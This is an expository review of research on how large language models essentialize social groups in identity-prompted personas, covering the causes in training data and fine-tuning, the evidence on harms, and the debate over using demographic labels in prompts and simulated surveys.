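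The distinctive words in model personas set groups apart in a similar way. If a body of text uses "resilient" mostly for women of color, resilience is evidence of membership in that group within the text. A reader or a model could then accept the generic "women of color are resilient" even if most of the women described were not especially resilient. However, this inference extends findings about animals and objects to people, and Abassy and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to social groups.

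In the twelve models they tested, from small open ones to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the two quantities affected acceptability ratings in the same direction as in people, though less clearly. Ratings were also higher for properties that are characteristic of a kind. But whether the model judged the statement to be factually accurate mattered most. Strikingness, which Leslie considers so important for prejudice, hardly mattered. When the researchers altered the internal activations of six small models so that a statement registered as more factual, its acceptability rating rose by up to 1.8 points in five of them. The same change for strikingness moved the rating by at most 0.07 points.

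Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues got a less reassuring result with social groups. Instead of asking for a rating, they tested which of "all", "most" and "some", or no quantifier at all, made the rest of a sentence most predictable to the model. If the property consists of tokens t₁ to tₘ, its average surprisal is:

H = −(1/m) × Σ log p(tᵢ | all earlier tokens)

The best-fitting quantifier is the one with the lowest H. If the probability of "murderers" is 0.02 after "All craguils are" and 0.01 after "Some craguils are", H is about 3.9 for "all" and 4.6 for "some", so "all" fits better. Craguils are an invented people, included to test the model on a group it had never encountered.

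In Mistral-7B, the quantifier that fit best was usually "all" for negative stereotypes and "most" for positive ones. Rewording the subject as "people who are" members of the group shifted the result towards "some" for real groups, but "all" remained the best fit for insults about invented ones. For real groups, the difference between negative and positive stereotypes is harder to interpret because the negative ones came from offensive posts, while the researchers generated the positive ones from customs and traditions. Still, a model can give measured ratings of generics when asked, yet favor a sweeping claim when it continues a hostile sentence.

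*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) found a related weakness in reasoning. Given "Birds fly," a reasoner should conclude that Tweety the bird flies, then drop that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Several leading models handled many such problems well, but most of the 28 models either treated generics as universal statements or failed to distinguish between conclusions that must be true and conclusions that allow exceptions. A model that makes either mistake could turn a loose generalization about a group into a claim about each member.

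### Answering an essentialist generalization

If a generic can hold despite exceptions, pointing to an exception is a weak reply. *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning* (Allaway, Taneja et al., 2023) compares five automatic replies to stereotypes such as "Scots are drunkards." Two give exceptions, one naming individuals and the other naming subgroups such as Scottish babies. A third extends the trait to a different group ("Americans can also be drunkards"), and a fourth extends it to people in general ("lots of people can be drunkards"). The fifth is always "All groups of people deserve tolerance."

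Crowd workers acting as content moderators chose the two replies they preferred to each of 227 stereotypes about 25 groups. The reply that lots of people have the trait was the most popular, and replies giving exceptions were the least popular. This fits Leslie's account, since a trait that anyone may have isn't distinctive of Scots. The exceptions were also more often wrong, because GPT-3 had supplied them. One reply listed Michael Jackson and Ryan Reynolds as Ethiopians. The exceptions ranked no higher when the researchers counted only replies that nobody had marked as incorrect.

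The workers chose the reply they would post, so their choices don't show whether a reply would change anybody's mind. Workers who agreed with a stereotype were especially likely to choose the reply that lots of people have the trait, perhaps because it concedes that the trait is real. Allaway and colleagues tested only negative stereotypes. "Lots of people are resilient" might work as an answer to the stock praise of Black women, but it could also sound like a refusal to acknowledge what some of them have endured.

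### What essentialist beliefs lead to

Rhodes and colleagues note that research has linked essentialism to harms such as prejudice, exaggerated ideas of how much groups differ, and support for policies that strengthen the boundaries between groups. In 2008 the psychologists Melissa Williams and Jennifer Eberhardt reported that people who thought of race as biological were more accepting of racial inequality and less interested in contact with members of other races. These effects were mostly independent of how prejudiced the participants were, which suggests that people who believe groups differ by nature can accept inequality between them without bearing any group ill will.

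Correlations between essentialism and prejudice don't show which causes the other, since a person who dislikes a group may find it convenient to think its faults are innate. *Essentialism promotes children's inter-ethnic bias* addresses this with an experiment on 48 Jewish Israeli six-year-olds, each given one of three stories. The first presented ethnicity as inherited and stable and the members of each ethnic group as alike. The second mentioned ethnicity without these claims, and the third was essentialist about animals. The second story serves as a control, separating the effect of essentialism from that of merely drawing attention to Jews and Arabs. As its title indicates, the study links essentialism to greater bias, but with only 16 children per story, the size of the effect is uncertain.

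The kind of trait also matters. Gill and Mendes studied how Black participants thought about white people and found that believing biology determines how white people behave predicted prejudice, while believing it determines how they look did not. Descriptions of inherited skin or hair may therefore do less damage than descriptions of inherited temperament, though a persona whose "crown" of hair comes from generations of strong women combines inherited looks with inherited temperament.

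Some essentialist beliefs about sexual orientation are associated with tolerance. Nick Haslam and Sheri Levy found in 2006 that people who considered homosexuality biologically based and fixed early in life tended to have less negative attitudes towards gay people, while those who thought gay and straight people were two sharply distinct types tended to have more negative ones. A plausible reason is that people don't blame others for what they can't change, but believing in a clear boundary makes gay people seem foreign whether or not they are blamed.

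A 2013 meta-analysis by Erlend Kvaale and colleagues found a similar trade-off for mental illness: biological explanations reduce blame but make people more pessimistic about recovery. Whether an essentialist portrayal harms its subjects thus depends on the group and on which part of essentialist belief it encourages. A text that presents a disability as inborn may spare disabled people blame while suggesting that nothing in their lives can change.

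### Readers of model-written portrayals

None of the studies of model text described above measured readers' beliefs about a group before and after they read identity-prompted output. Sommerauer and colleagues measured features of the texts, and Allaway and colleagues asked people to choose replies. The claim that such portrayals spread essentialist beliefs therefore relies on an analogy with experiments like those on Zarpies.

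The analogy is imperfect because a persona who says "I am petite" or "my heritage gives me strength" is talking about one individual. Such sentences resemble "this Zarpie sleeps in tall trees", which produced less essentialism than the generic sentence, so a single persona may affect a reader's beliefs less than its stock traits suggest.

A sentence about one person can still lead readers to essentialize a group, because, as Grice observed, listeners expect remarks to be relevant. Saul's example is "My friend has a friend who's Asian and he's abusive to his wife", which suggests that being Asian has something to do with the abuse. A persona who begins with her race and goes on to her resilience similarly suggests that the two are connected. Repetition may also matter. The Zarpie books gave each individual a different habit, whereas model personas for one group share the same few traits. A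 reader who meets ten resilient Black women may therefore generalize without reading a generic sentence.

In a related 2024 experiment, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot showed people images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, most of which depicted white men. Afterwards, participants more often picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager. No caption stated a generalization, so repeated examples were enough to change a judgment about who does a job. The experiment didn't test whether participants thought white men were managers by nature.

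Summaries of a model's output can also introduce generics. A company that questions 100 simulated blind users will probably circulate a summary, perhaps written by another model, rather than all 100 answers. The summary would naturally include a sentence such as "blind users prefer sound to text." The product team would then read a generic about a real group, based on answers that varied less than real blind users' answers would have.

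## Why models produce these portrayals

Models from several companies write similar personas for the same groups, so the cause is probably something the models share. They learn from much of the same text, and their developers train them in similar ways. Researchers have proposed causes in both the text and the training, and several may operate at once. Models may mention heritage for one reason and describe it in such glowing terms for another.

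### Text about a group and text by its members

Web pages rarely say which social groups their authors belong to. A blind person's soup recipe looks like anyone else's, so training on it doesn't teach a model to connect it with blindness. The words "a blind person" mostly appear in discussions of blind people, which sighted people may well have written. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that a model given an identity prompt therefore draws more on text about the group than on text by its members.

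If so, models should sound most like outsiders when they play groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. The results roughly fit: the three personas that sounded most like outsiders when describing life in their group were White people, who seldom mention their own race, and nonbinary people and people with impaired vision, who are often the subject of other people's debates. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they didn't count how often outsiders and members write about each group.

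They also ran a partial test in which they replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, using two names each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. People's names often appear next to text they wrote, whatever its subject. With names, the answers for the Black personas were often closer to those of real group members, with exceptions such as Black men in Llama-2. Names helped less for the white personas. Lutz and colleagues found that names reduced the share of stereotyped self-descriptions in every model they tested, as did presenting the prompt as an interview.

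However, a name is a weaker cue to race than a label and doesn't prompt the persona to talk about race, so stereotypes could decline because the model gives identity less weight, not because the apparent author has changed. Names also can't show that someone is blind or nonbinary, so the test leaves out two of the groups for which the argument matters most.

### What writers choose to mention

Reporting bias is writers' tendency to mention what seems notable and omit what readers will assume. It helps explain why some groups are marked and others aren't, and it affects which texts contain a group's label. A newspaper may not mention that an accountant is Black in a story about tax law, but it will in a story about discrimination at her firm.

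Suppose a newspaper prints 900 stories about the work of Black professionals and 100 about the racism they face. It mentions race in 5% of the stories about work and 90% of the stories about racism. Two-thirds of the stories that mention race (90 of 135) are then about racism, although only a tenth of all the stories are. A model that learned from these stories would connect the label "Black" with hardship, even if every sentence were accurate and every reporter were Black.

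Reporting bias can explain why personas of Black women are full of references to resilience and community. Authorship doesn't explain this, because on most measures the personas were no closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers. If members also tend to mention their race when they write about hardship or pride, a model could learn the pattern from text by either group.

The experiment with names can't separate the two explanations, because people attach their names to text on every subject. Reporting bias doesn't explain the cheerful tone either, since articles about discrimination contain plenty of anger and the personas contain hardly any. Cheng and colleagues didn't trace the personas back to training text, but researchers could do this for models whose developers publish their training data, such as Olmo 3.

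### Why a good fit does not remove variety

Pre-training usually minimizes a measure of error called cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(a) log q(a)

Here p(a) is how often continuation a really occurs, and q(a) is the probability the model gives it. The error is lowest when q equals p, not when the model always gives the most common answer. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that this kind of training rewards the more likely output and so discourages a wide range of answers, but their claim needs qualifying for this reason.

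Cross-entropy loss penalizes a model for underestimating how common a minority answer is. Suppose 70% of a group favors a policy and 30% opposes it. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.61, and one that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.76. A model that is certain of the majority answer has an infinite loss, because it assigns zero probability to an answer that 30% of the group gives. The same applies to subgroups. If Black women wrote a tenth of the answers labeled "woman", a model that fitted those answers perfectly would produce theirs a tenth of the time.

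Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove a limit on how much variety a well-fitted model can lose. They measure repetition by the chance that two independent answers match, C(p) = Σ p(a)². It is 0.58 for the real group in the example and 0.82 for the model that assigns 0.9 and 0.1. The limit is:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's error exceeds the lowest possible error. In the example, the divergence is about 0.15, so the gap can't exceed 0.39, and the actual gap is 0.24. As the excess error approaches zero, the gap must too.

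A model can still give uniform answers for other reasons. Pre-training fits a model to web text rather than to a social group, so if most text that mentions blind people is about eyesight, even a model that fits the text perfectly will reproduce that emphasis. Real models also fit their data imperfectly, and Skobelev and colleagues show that some of the resulting errors always increase repetition, while others can increase or reduce it. When they trained small models from scratch on an artificial language, the models with the least data were too varied, but most of the others were too repetitive.

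Sampling can also narrow the output. Lowering a setting called temperature makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become about 0.84 and 0.16. But Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson still found flattening at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. When they raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, its text became incoherent, and by three of their four measures it was still less varied than people's answers.

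Skobelev and colleagues also tested whether further likelihood training would restore variety. They fine-tuned four small chat models on real people's answers to three large surveys, with prompts that named each respondent's demographic group. Before fine-tuning, three of the models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real group members did. After about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human rate on all three surveys. The fourth model, which started closest to the human rate, at first became much more repetitive.

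Likelihood training therefore doesn't make flat answers inevitable. The experiment also paired each answer with the group of the person who gave it, information that web text usually lacks. But the match rate measures only variety. If 70% of a group were in favor and 30% opposed, a model that reversed those percentages would still get a perfect score.

### How later training narrows the output

After pre-training, developers usually train a model on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Many then use preference tuning, which trains the model on human or automated judgments of which outputs are better. Preference tuning trains the model to produce outputs that score well rather than to reproduce a distribution faithfully. A penalty with strength β discourages the model from moving too far from where it started.

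*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that the standard method greatly over-represents the majority when people's preferences conflict. Suppose a model initially writes resilient personas and career-minded ones equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the resilient ones. Under the usual model of preferences, the best-scoring policy favors resilient personas by odds of (60/40)^(1/β). If β is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so a modest majority of raters can almost eliminate the career-minded personas.

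Raters may also prefer whatever is typical. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and attribute it to people's liking for familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to score an answer as more helpful if an untuned model considered it more probable. If p₀ is the original model's distribution and several answers are equally good, *Verbalized Sampling* derives the tuned distribution as:

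p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^λ, where λ = 1 + α/β

The study estimated the strength of the raters' bias, α, at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which untuned model was used to measure typicality. Any positive α makes λ greater than 1, which favors common answers. Shares of 70% and 30% become 84% and 16% when λ is 2, and about 99% and 1% when λ is 5. A stock persona is likely to be typical text, so the same process could favor it, but these raters were judging general helpfulness, not portrayals of groups.

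Comparisons of models before and after preference tuning mostly support this account. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) compared five pairs of small open models, where only one model in each pair had preference tuning. They gave the models personas with a race, gender, age, hometown and job, then asked which color went with a word, or which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. The models with preference tuning were generally less varied. But the models without it also fell short of human variety, so preference tuning can't be the only cause.

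In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of Olmo 3 through each stage of training. The table shows how much the variety in meaning among the models' answers changed, as a percentage of the pre-trained model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Stage | Think version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
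| Preference tuning | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

The Think version was trained on worked solutions from only two other models and lost most of its variety before preference tuning began. The Instruct version started from the Think version's fine-tuned model and recovered some variety during its own supervised stage, which used examples from more sources. Narrow example answers can therefore reduce variety as much as preference tuning does. Versions that skipped supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the variety.

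The answers' meanings converged even as their vocabulary stayed varied or grew more varied. Personas could similarly describe the same resilient woman in different words, but this is an analogy, since none of the 15 tasks used identity prompts.

Given these results, the flat answers from Wizard Vicuna Uncensored don't show that pre-training alone is responsible for flatness. The model's training examples had no refusals or moralizing, but they were still chatbot answers.

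Later training can leave a model able to describe variety that it can't produce. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models had to choose among options that should have been equally likely, and more than 94% of their answers were the same option. In some cases, the model's odds of choosing the favored option were over a million to one. This may be why GPT-4o-mini represented disagreement better when it described 1,000 people at once than when it played them one at a time.

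### From hostile to flattering stereotypes

Preference tuning could also explain why personas are so complimentary. Cheng and colleagues point out that the item closest to stereotyping in a rating guide OpenAI published was whether an output "denigrates a protected class". Raters who followed it would mark down an insult but might approve of a persona whose strength comes from her ancestors. The researchers also suggest that the compliments could reflect a change in the training text, because Americans' ethnic stereotypes have become less negative.

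Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the adjectives for African Americans became much more favorable, while those for speakers of African American English hardly changed. This supports the first explanation. But Hofmann and colleagues also tested RoBERTa and T5, two older models that were not trained on human feedback. When the prompt named African Americans, both models produced more favorable adjectives than people gave in any of the surveys. Models can therefore produce flattering stereotypes without training on human feedback, although such training may make them more common.

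*Aligned but Blind* (2025) found a similar split between explicit and implicit bias by comparing a model before and after alignment training. In one test, the model matched the words "black" and "white" with negative and positive words. An unbiased model would match "black" with the negative words half the time. This model did so 64.1% of the time before alignment and 91.4% afterwards, although alignment had reduced its explicit bias. According to the paper, the aligned model treats the ambiguous words as colors, so it doesn't apply the caution it has learned about race. When the prompt included racial names, the aligned model's figure fell to 38.5%. Identity prompts name the group, so they should trigger that caution and produce polite personas.

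Some of the pleasant tone may come from supervised fine-tuning rather than preference tuning. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), supervised fine-tuning raised a small Llama model's agreeableness score by 22.9 points, while preference tuning added only 0.6. These scores describe the model's default personality, though, and an identity prompt assigns it a different character.

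### Exaggerating real differences

In 2016 the economists Pedro Bordalo, Katherine Coffman, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed that many stereotypes exaggerate a real difference, or "kernel of truth". In their model, people overweight traits that are more common in one group than in another. The representativeness of a trait a for group G, compared with group H, is:

P(a | G) / P(a | H)

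Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) give the example of red hair in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*. About 10% of people of Irish descent have it, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. People picture the Irish as red-haired because the trait is more than five times as common among them, even though about nine in ten don't have it.

For opinions on a numerical scale, the model becomes:

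believed average of G = (1 + γ) × true average of G − γ × true average of H

Beliefs are accurate when γ is 0. If Republicans average 5 and Democrats 3 on some question and γ is 0.5, people will believe the averages are 6 and 2, which doubles the gap. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes how this kind of exaggeration can lead people to believe that small differences between groups are much larger than they are.

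Jeoung and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, to place the two American parties on ten election survey questions, then compared the answers with party supporters' self-reported positions. The average γ was between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models and 0.44 for people who answered the same questions about the parties. On a questionnaire about moral values, γ was positive for five models but −0.33 for Llama3-8b. The averages are only rough because the values varied so much between questions.

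The models exaggerated real party differences, usually more than people did. But a positive γ doesn't prove that they overweighted representative traits, because anything that pushes answers towards the extremes could also make γ positive. A more specific test is whether the models' errors grew with the representativeness of the most distinctive answers. The relationship had the expected sign for Democrats in all six models, but on the election survey it had the opposite sign for Republicans in Llama2-70b and, very slightly, in GPT-4.

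The theory also has trouble explaining the results for other groups. GPT-4o-mini nearly doubled the effect of gender on opinions but left the effect of race about the same, although race has the larger effect in reality. A single γ would have enlarged both. The words that distinguished Black participants' self-descriptions, such as "skills" and "career", were also not the ones models favored for Black personas. If "resilience" has a kernel of truth, it probably lies in how often the training text connects the word with Black people, not in how they describe themselves. The theory would then add to the reporting-bias explanation rather than replace it.

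### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also examine how a model processes an identity word. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, gave small Llama and Qwen models multiple-choice exam questions and told them to answer as, for example, an "Asian student" or a "good student". They picked questions that a model answered correctly with one identity and incorrectly with another. They reran the prompt that produced the wrong answer, but replaced the output of one model component with its output from the run with the correct answer. If this makes the correct answer more likely, the component carries information about the identity that affects the answer.

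The largest effects came from the first few multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately, and from the middle attention layers, which move information between tokens. In the first layer, changing the output at the identity word alone had nearly the same effect as changing it at every word. The early layers had no direct effect on the answer, so they must have acted through later ones. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early layers build a detailed representation of the identity and the middle layers use it. Several attention heads, the smaller units within attention layers, gave extra weight to words for race.

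This shows how one word can influence an answer, but it reveals little about portrayals, because the models chose among four letters rather than describing anyone. The effects were also tiny. The average probability of the correct answer was only 0.0027 lower for personas with negative labels, such as "dumb student", than for those with positive ones, and the results for race showed no clear stereotyped pattern. Extra attention to a racial word isn't evidence of a stereotype either, since a model has to process the word to follow the prompt. These results are compatible with all the proposed causes, because those causes concern what a model learned to associate with a group, not where it stores the association.

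### Causes tested and causes inferred

Researchers have tested the effects of later training most directly, by comparing the same model before and after it. These comparisons show that supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning can both reduce variety, and the survey experiment shows that suitable examples can restore it. But none of these studies measured essentialized descriptions of groups. The claim that human feedback made stereotypes flattering rests mainly on comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which may differ in other ways too.

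Researchers have tested the authorship explanation only by using names in prompts, not by changing the training text. The evidence on overweighting also comes from changing prompts. Jeoung and colleagues found that warning models about overweighting usually reduced exaggeration, but asking them for reasons often worked about as well, so the improvement doesn't show that the models had been overweighting.

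None of these studies manipulated reporting bias to test its effect. An experiment could do so by training two small models on different versions of the same collection of texts, all by authors whose identities are known. One version would keep only the authors' own mentions of identity, and the other would also label every text with its author's identity. If the second model wrote less stereotyped personas, that would show that selective mention of identity is a cause. A third version, with the same labels attached only to texts by people outside the labeled group, would separately test the effect of authorship.

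## Whether identity belongs in the prompt

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson raise an objection to identity prompts that would apply even if better training one day made personas more varied and accurate. They argue that using these prompts is essentializing in itself, because naming a group to get a different answer already treats identity as the thing that makes answers differ.

### The argument and its premises

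The argument takes up only a few lines of their paper. Spelled out, it has three premises:

- Someone who names a group in a prompt assumes that membership makes answers differ.
- To assume this is to treat the group as having fixed characteristics.
- Treating groups this way reinforces the belief that the differences between them are innate.

If all three are true, people should avoid naming a group whenever another prompt would serve their purpose.

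Most people who write identity prompts assume that group membership affects the answers, since otherwise they would have little reason to mention it. The main exception is auditors who name groups to test whether a model treats them alike.

A prompt can name a group without treating it as having a fixed nature. The American military draft has applied to men but not women, so men and women might well give different answers about whether they worry about being drafted. That difference would come from a law, which Congress could change. Someone who names a group in a prompt is asking how probable an answer is given membership in that group. The probability can differ between groups for any reason, including laws, income or where people live. Pollsters rely on the same kind of difference when they report opinions by race.

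Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson cite an essay by the political theorist Anne Phillips for the claim that essentialism is harmful, but the essay does not support a blanket objection. In *What's wrong with essentialism?* (2010), Phillips writes that "acknowledging difference is not necessarily essentialist." She separates four things that people call essentialism. The first is attributing a trait to everyone in a category. The second is explaining the trait by the category itself, as when someone says that women are caring because they are women and ignores how their society divides work. The third is speaking of "women" or "the working class" as a single political actor. The fourth is telling someone who lacks a supposedly defining trait that they don't really belong.

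Phillips considers generalization a matter of degree. Few people object when police assume that a violent offender is more likely to be a man, but she objects to marriage laws that treat every young person from an ethnic minority as a likely victim of coercion. By this standard, naming a group in a prompt is not essentialist in itself. The output can still be essentialist, even in the sense of denying that some people belong to the group. For example, if every simulated nonbinary person uses "they", the sample leaves out nonbinary people who use "he".

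The argument would also count against the alternatives that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest, prompting with political views or personality types, since these rely equally on the assumption that an attribute makes answers differ. A personality type even sounds more like an inner nature than a race does. The objection must therefore depend on something particular to race, gender and disability. The obvious candidate is history, since people have long treated these differences as innate and used them to justify discrimination.

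A weaker version of the argument still holds, namely that naming such a group carries a risk that naming a star sign does not. The size of the risk depends on what the model writes and how readers respond to it. GPT-4 opened some answers with "Hey sis" and "Oh, honey" when answering as a Black woman, and with "Hey buddy" when answering as a white man. The evidence that such text changes readers' beliefs is still indirect.

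In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) similarly objects to bare labels such as "Black woman" but also rejects ignoring identity. Lin prefers to put identity in context, for example by describing a young Black woman who works in tech and faces the challenges of a male-dominated field. As Lin acknowledges, any such description may reflect what its author thinks is important about the identity. Lin's example includes the assumption that the woman's gender makes her job more difficult.

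### Variety without demographic labels

If other prompts produce equally varied answers, someone who only wants variety doesn't need to risk using identity prompts. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested this by having models comment on a friend's post about moving to a new planet, list possible harms of an app for renting other people's personalities, and give opinions on technology in therapy.

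For each type of prompt, the researchers collected 99 answers, 33 for each of three identities. The demographic prompts used race, gender, combinations of the two, age or disability. The alternatives were Myers-Briggs personality types, political leanings, star signs and random personas that crowd workers had written, each at least five sentences long, with details such as a cat named George. The researchers also collected answers to prompts with no identity.

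They measured coverage, meaning how many distinct answers a set contains. One measure was the number of different ratings on a five-point scale. Another, the determinant of the embeddings' covariance matrix, multiplies the variances along the matrix's main directions. With only 99 answers and embeddings of several hundred numbers, the full determinant would be zero, so the calculation needs fewer dimensions or some correction, and the scores may depend on which. The third measure, the Vendi score, estimates the effective number of different answers:

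V = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between answers, divided by the number of answers. V ranges from 1, if all 99 answers are identical, to 99, if they have nothing in common.

All four models could reach their highest coverage without a demographic prompt. Random personas usually produced the highest coverage, except in Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, where star signs and personality types did well. Prompts with no identity tended to produce the lowest coverage.

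This is good evidence against using demographic labels merely to vary a brainstorming session, but weaker evidence that random personas produce better ideas. Their answers often repeated details from the persona, which raised the determinant, but mentioning a cat in an opinion about therapy doesn't necessarily make the opinion new. The random personas were also much longer than a label such as "a Millennial", and their prompts began "You live in America and" rather than "Speak from the perspective of". A fairer test would match the length and wording, then have people judge how useful the ideas were.

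Coverage also can't detect essentialized answers. Suppose a model has one stock answer for each of three groups and repeats each answer 33 times. If the three answers have nothing in common, V is 3, which is better than the 1 for a model that gives everyone the same answer.

The experiment also doesn't settle cases in which identity matters. In a footnote, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept that people in different social positions may notice different harms, and they leave such cases to their analysis of questions where identity is relevant. But one of their three tasks is about harms. A blind person might spot a danger in the personality app that no star-sign prompt would elicit, and the measures would count it as only one more distinct answer, however serious it was.

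### The cost of ignoring groups

Angelina Wang, who led that study, also led *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known argument against removing group differences from AI systems. Wang and colleagues observe that most fairness tests reward a model for treating every group the same. They reviewed 37 fairness tests and found that a model that ignored group differences entirely could do well on 32 of them. But equal treatment is sometimes a mistake. Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis, and Claude wrongly answered that American military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

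The researchers wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Some questions concern facts, such as which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum from a given country. Others depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

Let N be the number of questions on which the groups should be distinguished, A the number of these on which the model picks the right group, and W the number of other questions on which it wrongly picks a group. The two scores are:

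difference awareness = A / N

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

If a model picks the right group on 600 of 1,000 questions and wrongly distinguishes groups on 200 others, its two scores are 0.6 (600 of 1,000) and 0.75 (600 of 800). Guessing would score about 0.33 on each.

GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these measures. Across the ten models tested in late 2024, more capable ones were better at distinguishing the two kinds of question but no better at recognizing differences. Instructions to avoid bias usually made the results worse. When told to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither gender was.

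Prompts that encouraged models to distinguish groups raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, so no general instruction solved the problem. Wang, Phan and colleagues warn that distinguishing groups in the wrong situation is discrimination and essentializes the differences. Their work is compatible with the objection to identity prompts because the questions test what a model can report about groups, and it can report that a rule affects Muslims differently without answering as a Muslim.

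Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can often recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models first decide whether group membership should matter in a situation, then answer the question. This gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. In 38 of the 40, it beat a prompt that merely defined the two principles, so the gain didn't come only from mentioning that groups can differ. But giving models the correct first decision sometimes left their final answers no better or made them worse, so separating the two steps is not a complete solution.

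The tests that Zhang and colleagues used all depend on values, including support for affirmative action, so a higher score partly reflects closer agreement with the people who wrote the questions. But the order of the steps is sensible, because it makes sense for anyone writing an identity prompt to decide whether and why group membership bears on the question before naming the group.

### Shared identity as a political choice

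Groups sometimes emphasize a common identity themselves. In the 1980s the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak described a "strategic" use of essentialism by historians who tried to recover the outlook of rebels from records left by the people who had suppressed them. To do so, they had to speak of a shared rebel consciousness, even though the idea was hard to defend in theory.

Feminists soon adopted the term for their own politics. Stone (2004), in *Essentialism and Anti-Essentialism in Feminist Philosophy*, explains that these feminists act as though women shared a nature, while knowing that they do not, so that women can act together. Stone's example is Luce Irigaray, who wrote that women's bodily rhythms attune them to nature and make disasters such as Chernobyl especially harmful to them. The claim is doubtful as biology, but it could encourage women to resist pollution together. Spivak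 later distanced herself from what she saw as misuses of the idea.

One objection is that a campaign founded on a fiction will pursue the wrong problems, probably those of its most privileged members. The feminist writer Denise Riley replied that the fiction works because the world already treats women as one group. Stone finds this inconsistent. If institutions treated all women alike, women would have much experience in common and the claim of unity would be partly true, but if the treatment varies, a claim of common experience won't match how they are treated.

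Stone proposes that women form a group because they share a history in which each generation reworks the ideas of femininity it inherits. Their experiences overlap, though no single feature is common to them all, and political alliances can form around the overlaps.

Strategic essentialism does little to justify a company simulating Black women. Members of a movement choose how to present themselves, can argue about it and can stop when it no longer helps them, but the people a model portrays have no such control. Phillips adds that even movements with good aims can end up deciding who really belongs. Stone's account is more useful because it explains how someone can name a group without believing that its members share a nature. But current sets of simulated women usually don't fit that account, because they don't vary as women's lives do.

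### When a simulated survey needs the label

Some survey organizations now simulate their own participants, whose identities they already know. In 2026 the Pew Research Center built "digital twins" of people on its panel by giving a model each person's demographic profile and earlier answers. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, tested which results require the profile.

The researchers used answers from 1,000 people in an older Pew survey on economic inequality and 1,513 Americans in an international survey on national identity. They gave eleven open models eight of a person's answers and had them predict the rest. In some conditions they also gave the models the person's demographic record, and in others a stranger's record, a census record or an invented persona. For the Pew survey, they then counted how many real group differences of at least 5 percentage points the models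 reproduced.

| What the model saw besides eight earlier answers | Real group differences reproduced |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.6% |
| The person's own record | 41.8% |
| A stranger's record | 11.6% |
| A census record | 13% |
| An invented persona | 18% |

The correct record clearly helps in comparing groups but adds little for other purposes. It reduced the error in predicting individuals by 3% in one survey and 1% in the other. It moved the overall distribution of answers less than 1 point closer to the real one, and a stranger's record did about as well. When the prompt left out the earlier answers, making it closer to an ordinary identity prompt, any record improved the overall distribution by 8 to 10 points, but a stranger's record reproduced only about 1% of the group differences.

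The model uses even a correct record mainly as a label. Real people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account. When the researchers shuffled the records among people, the model's answers differed by 51 points between the incomes it was shown, but by only 2 points between people's actual incomes. A company could therefore confirm that its simulated rich and poor people differ as real ones do without learning whether the model used the individuals' own answers.

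With the record, the models reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of those in attitudes. A regression trained on other participants' answers reproduced 92% and 77%, so the information was available. The models did worst on differences by religion and ethnic origin. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but in seven of the eleven models' answers, atheists were more likely to say so.

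The group differences in the models' answers were typically about a fifth of their real size. This seems to conflict with the evidence that identity over-determines simulated answers, but the audit's main counts cover only differences that exist among real people and omit those the models invent. Choosing large real differences also makes the models' versions look small, though the regression recovered more than half the real size for the same comparisons. A model can evidently exaggerate some group differences and miss others, which makes it hard to correct.

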